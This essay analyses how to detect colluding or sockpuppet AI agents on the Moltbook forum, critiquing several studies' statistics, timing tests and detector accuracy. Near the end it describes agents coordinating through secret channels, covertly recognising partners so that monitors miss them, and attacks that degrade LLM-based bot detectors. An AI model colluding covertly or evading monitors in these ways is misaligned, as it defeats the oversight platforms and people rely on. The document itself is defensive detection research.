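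A signal's usefulness depends on how much more often it appears among agents that share an operator than among those that don't. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents share an operator with another agent, and a signal appears in 40% of them and in 10% of the rest. It flags 400 agents correctly and 900 wrongly, so a flagged agent has a 31% chance of sharing an operator. If a second signal is equally good and independent of the first, agents with both have a 64% chance. A third such signal raises the chance to 88% for agents with all three.

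Only 20 of the agents that Zhang and colleagues flagged, about 0.5%, showed three or more signals. These 20 are good leads. They include seven accounts with names based on FloClaw, five on xmolt and five on lalala.

Even three signals may be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because they are often not independent. Strangers who download the same script for minting a token will post identical text, and if the script includes a timer they may also post at the same times, so one cause would produce two signals. On the other hand, a careful operator can avoid all four signals, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that surface signals may miss more sophisticated coordination.

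### One X handle with 2,328 agents

The X handle that claimed an agent may not reliably identify its operator, even though it names an owner. Mukherjee and colleagues list 2,328 agents, nearly a fifth of their dataset, under the handle mattprd, and the next largest handle has four. Taken at face value, this would mean that one operator ran all 2,328 agents and no other operator ran more than four.

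Moltbook's creator may have used some of these agents for maintenance and testing, but that hardly explains the whole group, which includes four of the ten most active agents in the dataset and the author of a popular post in Chinese about losing one's memory. A more ordinary possibility, which the paper doesn't rule out, is that the site or the crawler filled in the creator's handle when it had no other owner to show.

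Anyone who merges accounts by owner must first establish whether the owner field is correct. Merging all 2,328 would count every comment between them as self-engagement, including much of the discussion under the most popular posts. If the field is wrong, the largest sockpuppet network found on the forum would be an error in the analysis. A quick check is whether these agents resemble one another in timing and wording more than they resemble other agents. Asking some of the supposed owners would also help.

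The owner field can also make one person look like several, because one person can open many X accounts. Of the 18,651 owner accounts that Li examined, 30.9% had no followers, and 6.7% had handles of five letters followed by eight digits, a form typical of automatic registration.

### Does irregular timing mean a human?

Li uses the coefficient of variation, a measure of how regularly an account posts, to test whether a person was prompting it. Scores below 0.5 count as autonomous (15.3% of the accounts tested) and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). The remaining 29.9% fell in between, and another 46,094 accounts had too few posts to be scored.

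Posts that arrive completely at random, regardless of when earlier posts arrived, have a coefficient of 1. The median account scored 1.08, which is close to random, but people aren't the only source of randomness. The scores below are for invented agents that run entirely on timers.

| Scheduled agent | Coefficient | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hour check | 0 | Autonomous |
| Checks every four hours and posts at a random quarter of checks | 0.87 | Mixed |
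| Posts hourly, 12 times a day, then its owner's computer is off overnight | 1.66 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours, with one gap of 48 hours among 21 | 1.54 | Human-influenced |

In the second row, the score is √(1 − q), where q is the probability of posting at each check. An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks, so one that reads the feed and posts only when it has something to add will usually fail the test for autonomy.

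Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, which they took as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. The third row suggests another explanation, since OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine and laptops closed at night would produce the same daily cycle.

Automated agents can be irregular in practice. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the coefficient for the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their data, using comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine were irregular by their cut-off of 0.7. One of the 100 had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, which raises the coefficient.

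*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents whose operation is known because the researchers ran them. A timer started each agent every 20 minutes for a week, which would give 504 sessions, but each agent completed only about 400. When sessions failed because of server or rate limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. These restarts caused some of the unevenness in the agents' timing, but the researchers did not dictate posts.

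The division between human and autonomous activity is also less clear than the labels suggest. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the person who writes an agent's configuration determines what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. An agent that posts regularly can therefore count as autonomous even if its purpose came entirely from a person.

Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, borrowed Li's idea to study people and programs that launch cryptocurrency tokens. They do not treat a wallet as a person, and they treat regular timing only as "automation-consistent" behaviour, which is about as much as timing can support.

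### The shutdown as a test

Li did not know how any of the accounts were operated, so he used an outage to validate the test. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the security breach and had reset every agent's access key by the time it returned. Li reasoned that accounts run by people and accounts run by timers should return at different speeds. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

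The paper gives two incompatible accounts of which agents returned first after the shutdown. In one, human-run agents returned first because someone had to enter a new key. In the other, scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before their human operators did. The second account explains why 47.9% of active accounts scored as autonomous from February 3 to 6, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. The two explanations would still conflict even if human-run agents dominated the first six hours and scheduled agents the following days. If the reset affected every key, no agent could return until its owner acted, so the order of return mainly shows how soon owners noticed. The order also can't serve as a test if either result counts as confirmation.

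The baseline is also in doubt, because elsewhere in the paper the overall share of irregular accounts is 54.8%, not 36.9%. Using the higher figure reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33.

The shutdown may have produced the remaining difference. Any account that posted both before and after it has a gap of at least 44 hours, and the last row of the table shows that one such gap can move a perfectly regular agent above 1.0. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If that gap stayed in the data, accounts that returned quickly would tend to score as human-influenced no matter who ran them. The overall group includes many accounts that first posted after the restart and so have no such gap. Recalculating the scores using only posts from before the shutdown would show whether any difference remains.

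The shutdown dates also need checking. The methods section dates the shutdown from 17:35 on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, which is about 68 hours, not the stated 44. The introduction gives February 1 as the day the site went offline, and a start at 17:35 that day would give 44 hours. If January 31 is wrong, the paper's comparisons of content before and after the breach put a full day of ordinary activity in the wrong period.

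### Agents that know their teammates

Even if an analyst established that a group of agents had a common purpose, it would still be hard to tell whether they had planned anything together. Orlando and colleagues show this difficulty with a simulated campaign in which ten agents either knew only their goal, also knew their teammates, or planned together in private.

| | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Private planning |
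|---|---|---|---|
| Reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density within the team | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity within the team | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment of comments within the team | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Giving agents only a list of their teammates produced almost as much structure as planning did. Agents with the list began to support one another without being told to. One said it wanted to reshare a post because it "strongly supports my teammate's message". Others pursued the common goal by copying what had already worked for a teammate.

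The simulation ran only three times per condition, so small differences mean little. Reciprocity varied by about 0.07 between runs, which is more than the difference between the second and third columns.

The density and reciprocity figures also can't both be the directed measures used for Moltbook. Ten agents have 90 possible directed edges, so a density of 0.89 means about 80 are present. There are only 45 pairs of agents, so at least 35 pairs must be linked in both directions. Reciprocity would then be at least 88%, not the reported 68%. Orlando and colleagues may have counted a pair as linked if either agent had acted on the other. Their figures can be used to compare the three conditions with one another, but not with Moltbook.

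The second column is the most troubling for someone investigating a real forum, because an operator can get the benefits of a planned campaign by adding a list of names to each agent's prompt. The agents then don't need to discuss tactics, so a search for incriminating messages would find nothing. Their absence would be evidence against an agreement among the agents, but not against a common operator.

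### Changing something, or checking who owns what

If two explanations predict the same reply graph, no measure calculated from that graph can distinguish them, including a new centrality score or a better clustering algorithm. The analyst needs either a different kind of record or a change that affects only one of the possible causes.

A platform can make such changes deliberately. Suppose B often comments on posts after A has. The platform takes 100 posts on which A comments and hides A's comment from B on a random 50. If B comments on 30 of the posts where it can see A's comment and 28 of those where it can't, seeing A's comments made little difference to B. If B comments on only 5 of the posts where A's comment is hidden, imitation explains most of the overlap. The platform could test the feed's effect in the same way, by randomly varying which posts each agent sees.

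Testing for a trade of comments requires a different experiment. The platform could withhold A's comments from B's posts for a week and see whether B stops commenting on A's posts. An agent that comments out of interest has no reason to stop. Still, B stopping would not prove a trade, because a real conversation also lapses when one side goes quiet.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that report evidence. Its experiments vary the number of reports, how similar they are and whether they come from the same source, each as independently of the others as possible. In live forum data, these three usually change together.

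Accidental disruptions can sometimes show whether agents share a model or an owner. An outage at one model provider should silence every agent that uses its models, whoever owns them, while a power cut at one owner's house should silence only the agents running there. Moltbook's instructions have already provided several similar tests. On February 11 and 12, agents created up to 148,897 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this switch to a change in the platform's instruction files, but an analyst who had only the timestamps would see what looked like thousands of accounts changing tactics together. The researchers also found that agents largely ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the checklist the agents run, so the exact wording of an instruction can show which agents are following it.

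Ownership records can show whether one operator runs several agents, which no experiment on the feed addresses. Moltbook's exposed database listed about 88 registered agents per human owner, while public X handles suggest that nearly every owner has just one. The two figures cover different sets of agents, but the contrast shows how little public profiles reveal about ownership. A platform can also see login addresses, email accounts and the machines that send commands. A visit from OpenAI's network and the company's later confirmation established who ran the wiki agents, which the pattern of edits could not do.

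The forum often lacks the records needed to tell whether accounts share an operator. A company that hosts a language model knows which customer is paying for an agent's output, but not which forum account the output went to. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to connect the two. Someone who encounters a suspicious agent plants distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The model's provider then searches its logs for the canary to identify the customer. The researchers tested this on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. The method requires a cooperative provider, and it can't trace an agent whose owner runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

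Ownership records can also mislead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an attacker can gain more identities by compromising other people's agents instead of registering new ones. The records would then list many honest owners and would not identify the attacker. This would have been easy during Moltbook's first days, when anyone could post as any agent.

Ownership records also cannot reveal an agreement between agents that have different owners. To find one, an investigator needs to know what the agents read and wrote. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studied nine commercial models in a setting where agents could use a shared store of notes. Its logs record each operation, the result the agent received and whether the agent had read another agent's entry. This is enough to distinguish an agent that used another agent's note from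 one that reached the same answer independently, but none of the study's counts measures whether an agent wrote a note for another agent to find.

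## How accurate the detectors are and how they fail

A detector can flag accounts that do nothing wrong, and it can miss accounts that collude. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that collude. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of colluding accounts that the detector flags. Suppose 100 accounts on a forum collude and a detector flags 80 accounts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Either number alone can mislead. For example, a detector that flags every account has a recall of 100%. Many papers combine precision (P) and recall (R) in an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.67 for the detector that flags 80 accounts.

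Measuring a detector's accuracy requires knowing which accounts collude. Researchers get these labels from platforms, from human annotators, or by creating the colluding accounts themselves. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that lists of accounts that platforms took down are incomplete and favour what the platforms already detect. A detector scored against such a list gets no credit for finding colluding accounts that the platform missed.

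*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test in which human annotators were right about social spambots, which imitate ordinary users, less than 24% of the time. Language models can label far more accounts, but they have their own biases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which some models consistently labelled too little text as abusive, while models trained to be cautious labelled too much. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't remove a bias they all share.

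### Two-thirds of Moltbook's agents flagged as puppets

*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (August 2026) flagged 115,232 Moltbook agents as "puppets" for showing at least one of four signals. Some signals contributed far more than others.

| Signal | Rule | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
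| Bursts | At least three posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Duplication | Near-identical posts by one agent or a cluster of agents | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

The paper calls the flagged accounts coordinated, but an agent can post in bursts or repeat itself on its own. Only the synchrony signal requires several accounts to act together, and it flagged 27.

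The paper also describes the signals as independent, but its counts show that they are not. It reports 64,605 agents with at least two signals. Volume and synchrony together flagged at most 437 agents, so nearly all of the 64,605 must have shown both bursts and duplication, compared with about 45,700 expected if those two signals were unrelated. They can overlap because a script that posts the same text in a loop triggers both.

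The 94% precision figure is also uncertain. The researchers inspected only 200 flagged accounts, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 90% to 97%. More seriously, the inspectors had no list of true puppets to check against. They could confirm that an account repeated itself, but the detector had already established that.

The study did not estimate recall, which would require inspecting unflagged accounts. If the 94% precision is right, about 108,300 of the flagged accounts are puppets. Recall would then be 97% if 5% of the 59,226 unflagged accounts were also puppets, 82% if 40% were, and 65% if all were. The 65% minimum is high because the study flagged most of the forum's accounts.

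Removing the flagged accounts changed the study's network results, but the paper reports the change inconsistently. It treats a post's author and everyone who commented within the same hour as a group. In the main text, the average group shrinks from 9.93 agents to 5.54. The methods section gives the average before removal as 5.21, which is lower than the main text's average after removal.

Participation in groups became more equal after the removal, which seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that removal made the network's structure worse. The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents take part in equally many groups and approaches 1 when a few agents dominate. The main text reports a fall from 0.863 to 0.781, and the methods section reports a fall from 0.926 to 0.855. Smaller groups are also to be expected after deleting two-thirds of the accounts.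 A fair comparison would delete the same number of equally active accounts at random.

The researchers offer two explanations. The puppets may have damaged conversations that would otherwise have held together, or they may have supplied most of the group conversation. The data aren't enough to tell which is right.

### Labels that repeat the rule

Mukherjee and colleagues propose labeling their Moltbook dataset using both moderation and timing. A post counts as positive if Moltbook marked it as spam and several agents interacted with it within a short window. An agent counts as positive if it repeatedly joined such bursts. The researchers call these labels weak because moderation can be late, biased or incomplete, and they do not assume that agents without a positive label are innocent. They have not yet published results for a detector trained on the labels.

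Such a detector could score perfectly without learning anything about collusion, because with the spam marks and comment times as inputs, it only has to recover the rule that produced the labels. Without the spam marks, it would learn to predict what Moltbook's moderators tend to mark.

Suppose 100 accounts collude, but only the 40 that join bursts on posts marked as spam are labeled as colluding. A perfect detector flags all 100, but 60 of those flags are counted as mistakes, so its measured precision is 40%. A detector that finds only the 40 scores 100% on both precision and recall, so a researcher who chose between them by score would pick the worse one. Avoiding this requires labels based on evidence the detector doesn't use, such as login records.

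### Why random splits overstate accuracy

To test a detector, researchers usually set aside a random fifth of the accounts and train it on the rest. If one operator runs 50 accounts from a single script, about 40 end up in the training set and ten in the test set. The detector can recognise those ten by the script's wording or posting hours, which won't help it detect another operator's accounts.

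Mukherjee and colleagues warn that splitting data randomly into training and test sets leaks information about time and community. They recommend training on earlier periods and testing on later ones, and testing on submolts that the detector hasn't seen. On Moltbook, one change to the instruction files made thousands of agents switch from commenting to posting. A detector trained before the change could easily mistake the new routine for a coordinated campaign.

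Detectors have long performed poorly on operations that weren't in their training data. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) describes a test on nine datasets in which models trained on every botnet except one failed to detect the one left out.

A detector can also do well on one kind of AI-driven bot and badly on another. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) compares detectors on two datasets that contain such bots. One detector, LMBot, classified about 90% of accounts correctly in the first dataset and 48.5% in the second, BotSim-24. If the BotSim-24 test set has the same mix of accounts as the full dataset, labeling every account "human" would be correct about 66% of the time.

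Retraining helps against a known operation. In the DartPost experiment, where 80 bots adapted to avoid detection, La Gatta and colleagues tested detectors trained on older data, and most did little better than guessing. After retraining on accounts from the experiment, one detector's F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.72 and another's from 0.48 to 0.75. The researchers retrained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation. If the split mixed the four campaigns, as a random one would, each detector was trained on other bots from every campaign, so the improvement may not carry over to a new one.

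### Planting campaigns in real data

Antonakaki and Ioannidis obtained reliable labels by planting invented campaigns among real messages. They collected 1.07 million messages posted in 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025, about a fifth of them on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then added 5, 10 or 20 synthetic channels to their copy of the data. For each synthetic channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus either one or four posts a day promoting a fictional claim. They tested 20 kinds of campaign, which varied in wording, timing, links and number of channels, and generated each three times.

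They scored five detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three of the detectors look for a single surface pattern:

| Detector | AUC when the campaign shows the pattern | AUC when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | Uninformative |
| Synchronized posting | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

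The fourth detector compared wording and did moderately well on paraphrased posts, but its AUC fell to 0.63 when the campaign had only five channels. The fifth compared meaning, even between English and Russian, and had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign that promoted its claim four times a day.

Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel promoted a vague claim once a day, the meaning-based detector had an AUC of 0.94 for paraphrased posts and 0.87 for posts written in each channel's own voice. Yet on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Even with an AUC of 0.94, an average of 6% of ordinary channels rank as more suspicious than a given campaign channel, which is about 12 of the 195 ordinary channels and enough to fill the top ten.

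To catch 80% of the harder of these two campaigns, the detector wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels, or about four wrong flags for every correct one. It wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies naturally resemble one another. Some of the groups were small, so these percentages are uncertain.

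Planting known cases also tests the code. It could have exposed the errors in Murtuza's early analysis of the wiki.

### When language models write the background

The same researchers built a simulated version of the Telegram network, in which one language model played 100 channels and 20 official channels replayed their real messages. They planted campaigns there too, and every detector failed. The meaning-based detector's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary channels.

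The main cause was that the simulated background channels all reacted to the same news in the style of one model, so they looked coordinated even without a campaign. The median channel scored 6.1 on the meaning-based measure, compared with 0.14 in the real data. The campaign channels also posted about 45 ordinary messages a day instead of ten, which diluted the signal.

Moltbook's agents use various models and prompts, so they are probably more diverse than the simulated channels. But language models still write most of the text on Moltbook, so I don't expect a detector that works on human channels to work nearly as well there.

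In the simulation, up to 15 ordinary channels restated the campaign's claim in their own words when they could read its posts, and the detector wrongly flagged some of them. In each of the two runs with a paraphrased campaign, such channels made up 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels wrongly flagged.

### Simulated botnets and a real one

Qiao and colleagues placed 1,000 bots in a simulation of six Reddit news communities, alongside data from 1,907 real accounts. The bots ran on GPT-4o mini and were instructed to spread disinformation while also discussing ordinary news. A detector that used only text was right 50.8% of the time, and detectors that used profile statistics were right 71% to 78% of the time. The best detector, BotRGCN, also used the network of interactions and reached 89.9%.

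A newer simulation suggests that this advantage depended partly on unrealistic networks. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier simulated botnets consisted mostly of isolated accounts. They trained their own bots on patterns from human networks and combined 1,000 of them with 1,000 real accounts. BotRGCN classified 72.4% of these accounts correctly. When they removed the two components that made the network more human-like, its accuracy rose to 87.5%.

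The paper also compares the 72.4% with BotRGCN's 89.9% on the earlier BotSim accounts, but this comparison may not be fair. The researchers say they trained the detectors on older Twitter data. However, their BotSim results exactly match those of Qiao and colleagues, and the BotSim dataset has its own training set. If they took the figures from the earlier paper, BotRGCN was trained on BotSim's bots but not on the new ones.

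Real botnets don't necessarily look like either simulation. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2024) identified and hand-checked 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. These accounts replied to and retweeted one another in a dense cluster, unlike the isolated bots in most simulations. Their coordination made them detectable, while classifiers for machine-written text could not distinguish them from human accounts. Still, researchers can only describe the botnets they find, and one whose accounts avoided replying to one another would have been harder to find.

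Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared their simulated channels with the real ones. On the first day of the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, posts about the conflicts rose 10.6-fold on the real channels but only 2.2-fold in the simulation. A classifier distinguished simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

Those tests compare AI agents with channels run by people. A simulation of Moltbook would have to match how deployed agents behave, including their timers, crashes and restarts by their owners. Until a simulation does that, accuracy in simulation is better evidence of which detectors fail than of how often a working detector will be right.

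### When few accounts collude

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of a forum's 10,000 accounts collude. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 other accounts. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

A stricter threshold can raise precision a lot, but the detector then misses more colluding accounts. If it caught only half of the 100 colluding accounts and wrongly flagged one honest account in a thousand, it would flag 50 accounts correctly and about ten wrongly, a precision of about 83%.

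Published precision often comes from test sets where bots are common. In the DartPost data, 80 of 305 accounts (26%) were bots. One detector labelled every account a bot, so its precision should equal the share of bots in the test set. La Gatta and colleagues report a precision of 51%, not 26%, which suggests the test set was probably about half bots.

Their most precise method, which combined several detectors with human reports, had a precision of 87% and a recall of 67.5%. Half the accounts in the test set were bots, so it must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the accounts that weren't. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 70% for all 305 accounts and about 6% on a forum where 1% of accounts were bots.

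The problem is worse for pairs of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. A test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in 10,000 will flag about 5,000 innocent pairs. If the 100 colluding accounts form ten rings of ten, there are only 450 colluding pairs. A test that catches 90% of these will correctly flag 405, about 7% of all the pairs it flags.

If the 5,000 false pairs were spread at random, about 63% of accounts would belong to at least one, so flagging every account in a suspicious pair would mean flagging most of the forum.

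Requiring three accounts in which every pair looks suspicious works much better. There are about 167 billion sets of three accounts. If errors are independent, the chance that all three pairs in a set are false alarms is one in a trillion, so the expected number of false triangles is about 0.17. But agents that read the same feed on the same timer will produce false alarms together, so a real forum would have many more.

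### When operators adapt

Operators can learn from a published measure what to avoid. If a rule flags five accounts that comment within ten minutes, an operator can spread the comments over an hour. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* describes a bot developer who worked hard to keep activity below a detection threshold of 50 tweets and retweets. Bots can also adapt without knowing the rules, as those on DartPost did.

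Detectors that use language models are also vulnerable to attack. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein (2026) tested two kinds of attack that reduced accuracy by up to 48%.

A platform may not notice when its detector stops working. Suppose the detector catches 100 rings a month, and then 70 of them change their behaviour so that it misses them. It now catches 30, and its precision could stay the same. Anyone who looked only at the number of rings caught would think collusion had fallen by 70%.

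Agents can also coordinate in private messages or on another site, which adds no edges to the forum's reply graph. *Colosseum* (2026) tests what happens when agents that are supposed to cooperate get a secret channel, and examines whether judging their messages is enough or their actions need measuring as well. Forum analysts often have only the actions to work with.

Even public messages can be hard to interpret. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents recognised potential partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, and monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these contacts. The reply graph includes an edge for such a contact, but it looks like any other edge. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) instead examines the numerical activity inside the models that produces their messages. This requires access to the models, which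 a forum usually won't have.

Detection is still useful because avoiding several measures at once can force an operator to make sacrifices. In the Telegram tests, rewording and staggering posts had no downside for the operator. But the campaigns that also escaped the meaning-based detector made vaguer claims and promoted them once a day instead of four times. An operator who wanted the original volume at that pace would need four times as many accounts. On Moltbook, each account would need an owner's X account, which creates more records that could link the accounts.

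Combining detectors can also make them harder to fool. Orenstein's system of several language models was still 86% accurate under strong attacks that adapted to it. La Gatta and colleagues raised the precision of the best combination of detectors from 83% to 87% by adding human reports. They report the highest F1 score, 0.801, for a different combination, but this is impossible with its precision of 0.741 and recall of 0.746, because F1 can't exceed the average of the two. The highest valid score is 0.761, barely above the best single detector's 0.749.

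The false positive rate depends on how a platform combines signals as well as how many it has. Suppose five signals each have a false positive rate of 5% and make independent errors. Flagging every account that triggers at least one signal gives a false positive rate of 23%, while requiring at least two signals lowers it to 2.3%. The reduction is smaller if one cause can trigger several signals, as looping scripts did in the puppet study.

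### How much evidence each response needs

A platform can compare the benefit of acting against a colluding account, B, with the harm of acting against an honest one, C. If the probability that an account colludes is p, acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C)

A platform should be at least 90% sure that an account is colluding before removing it, if wrongly removing an honest account does nine times as much harm as removing a colluding one prevents. It needs to be only 25% sure before reducing an account's influence on rankings, if a wrong reduction does a third as much harm as a correct one prevents.

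Ranking changes need the least evidence because they are easy to reverse. A platform can count comments from fifty closely linked accounts as if they came from a few, without deciding whether the accounts colluded. I would still require repeated overlap that a shared feed doesn't explain. The platform should also check whether the change mainly affects one language or topic, since the Telegram detectors made far more mistakes about some communities than others.

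Most of the accounts that a detector sends to human reviewers may not be colluding. In the earlier example, 90 of the 585 flagged accounts collude, and checking all 585 at ten minutes each would take about 98 hours. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend treating coordination as a "risk signal" and showing reviewers the evidence, such as the timing and the repeated targets. Reviewers also need evidence that the detector didn't use, or they may only confirm that an account fits the detector's rule.

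User reports can help decide which accounts to review first. In the DartPost experiment, 47% of accounts reported once were bots, as were 63% of those reported twice. But participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, so a platform that relied on reports alone would miss nearly half.

Removing an account should require evidence beyond the reply graph, either ownership records, messages or an experiment that rules out a shared model or feed as the explanation. On Moltbook, proof that one person runs several accounts would be enough, even without proof of collusion, because it would show that the person broke the one-agent rule.

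Owners also need a way to appeal. Kath and colleagues suggest that language models could summarise the evidence for reviewers and draft explanations of their decisions. Successful appeals would reveal some of the detector's false alarms, though many honest owners won't appeal for an agent they have stopped using. To find what the detector misses, the platform would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged accounts.
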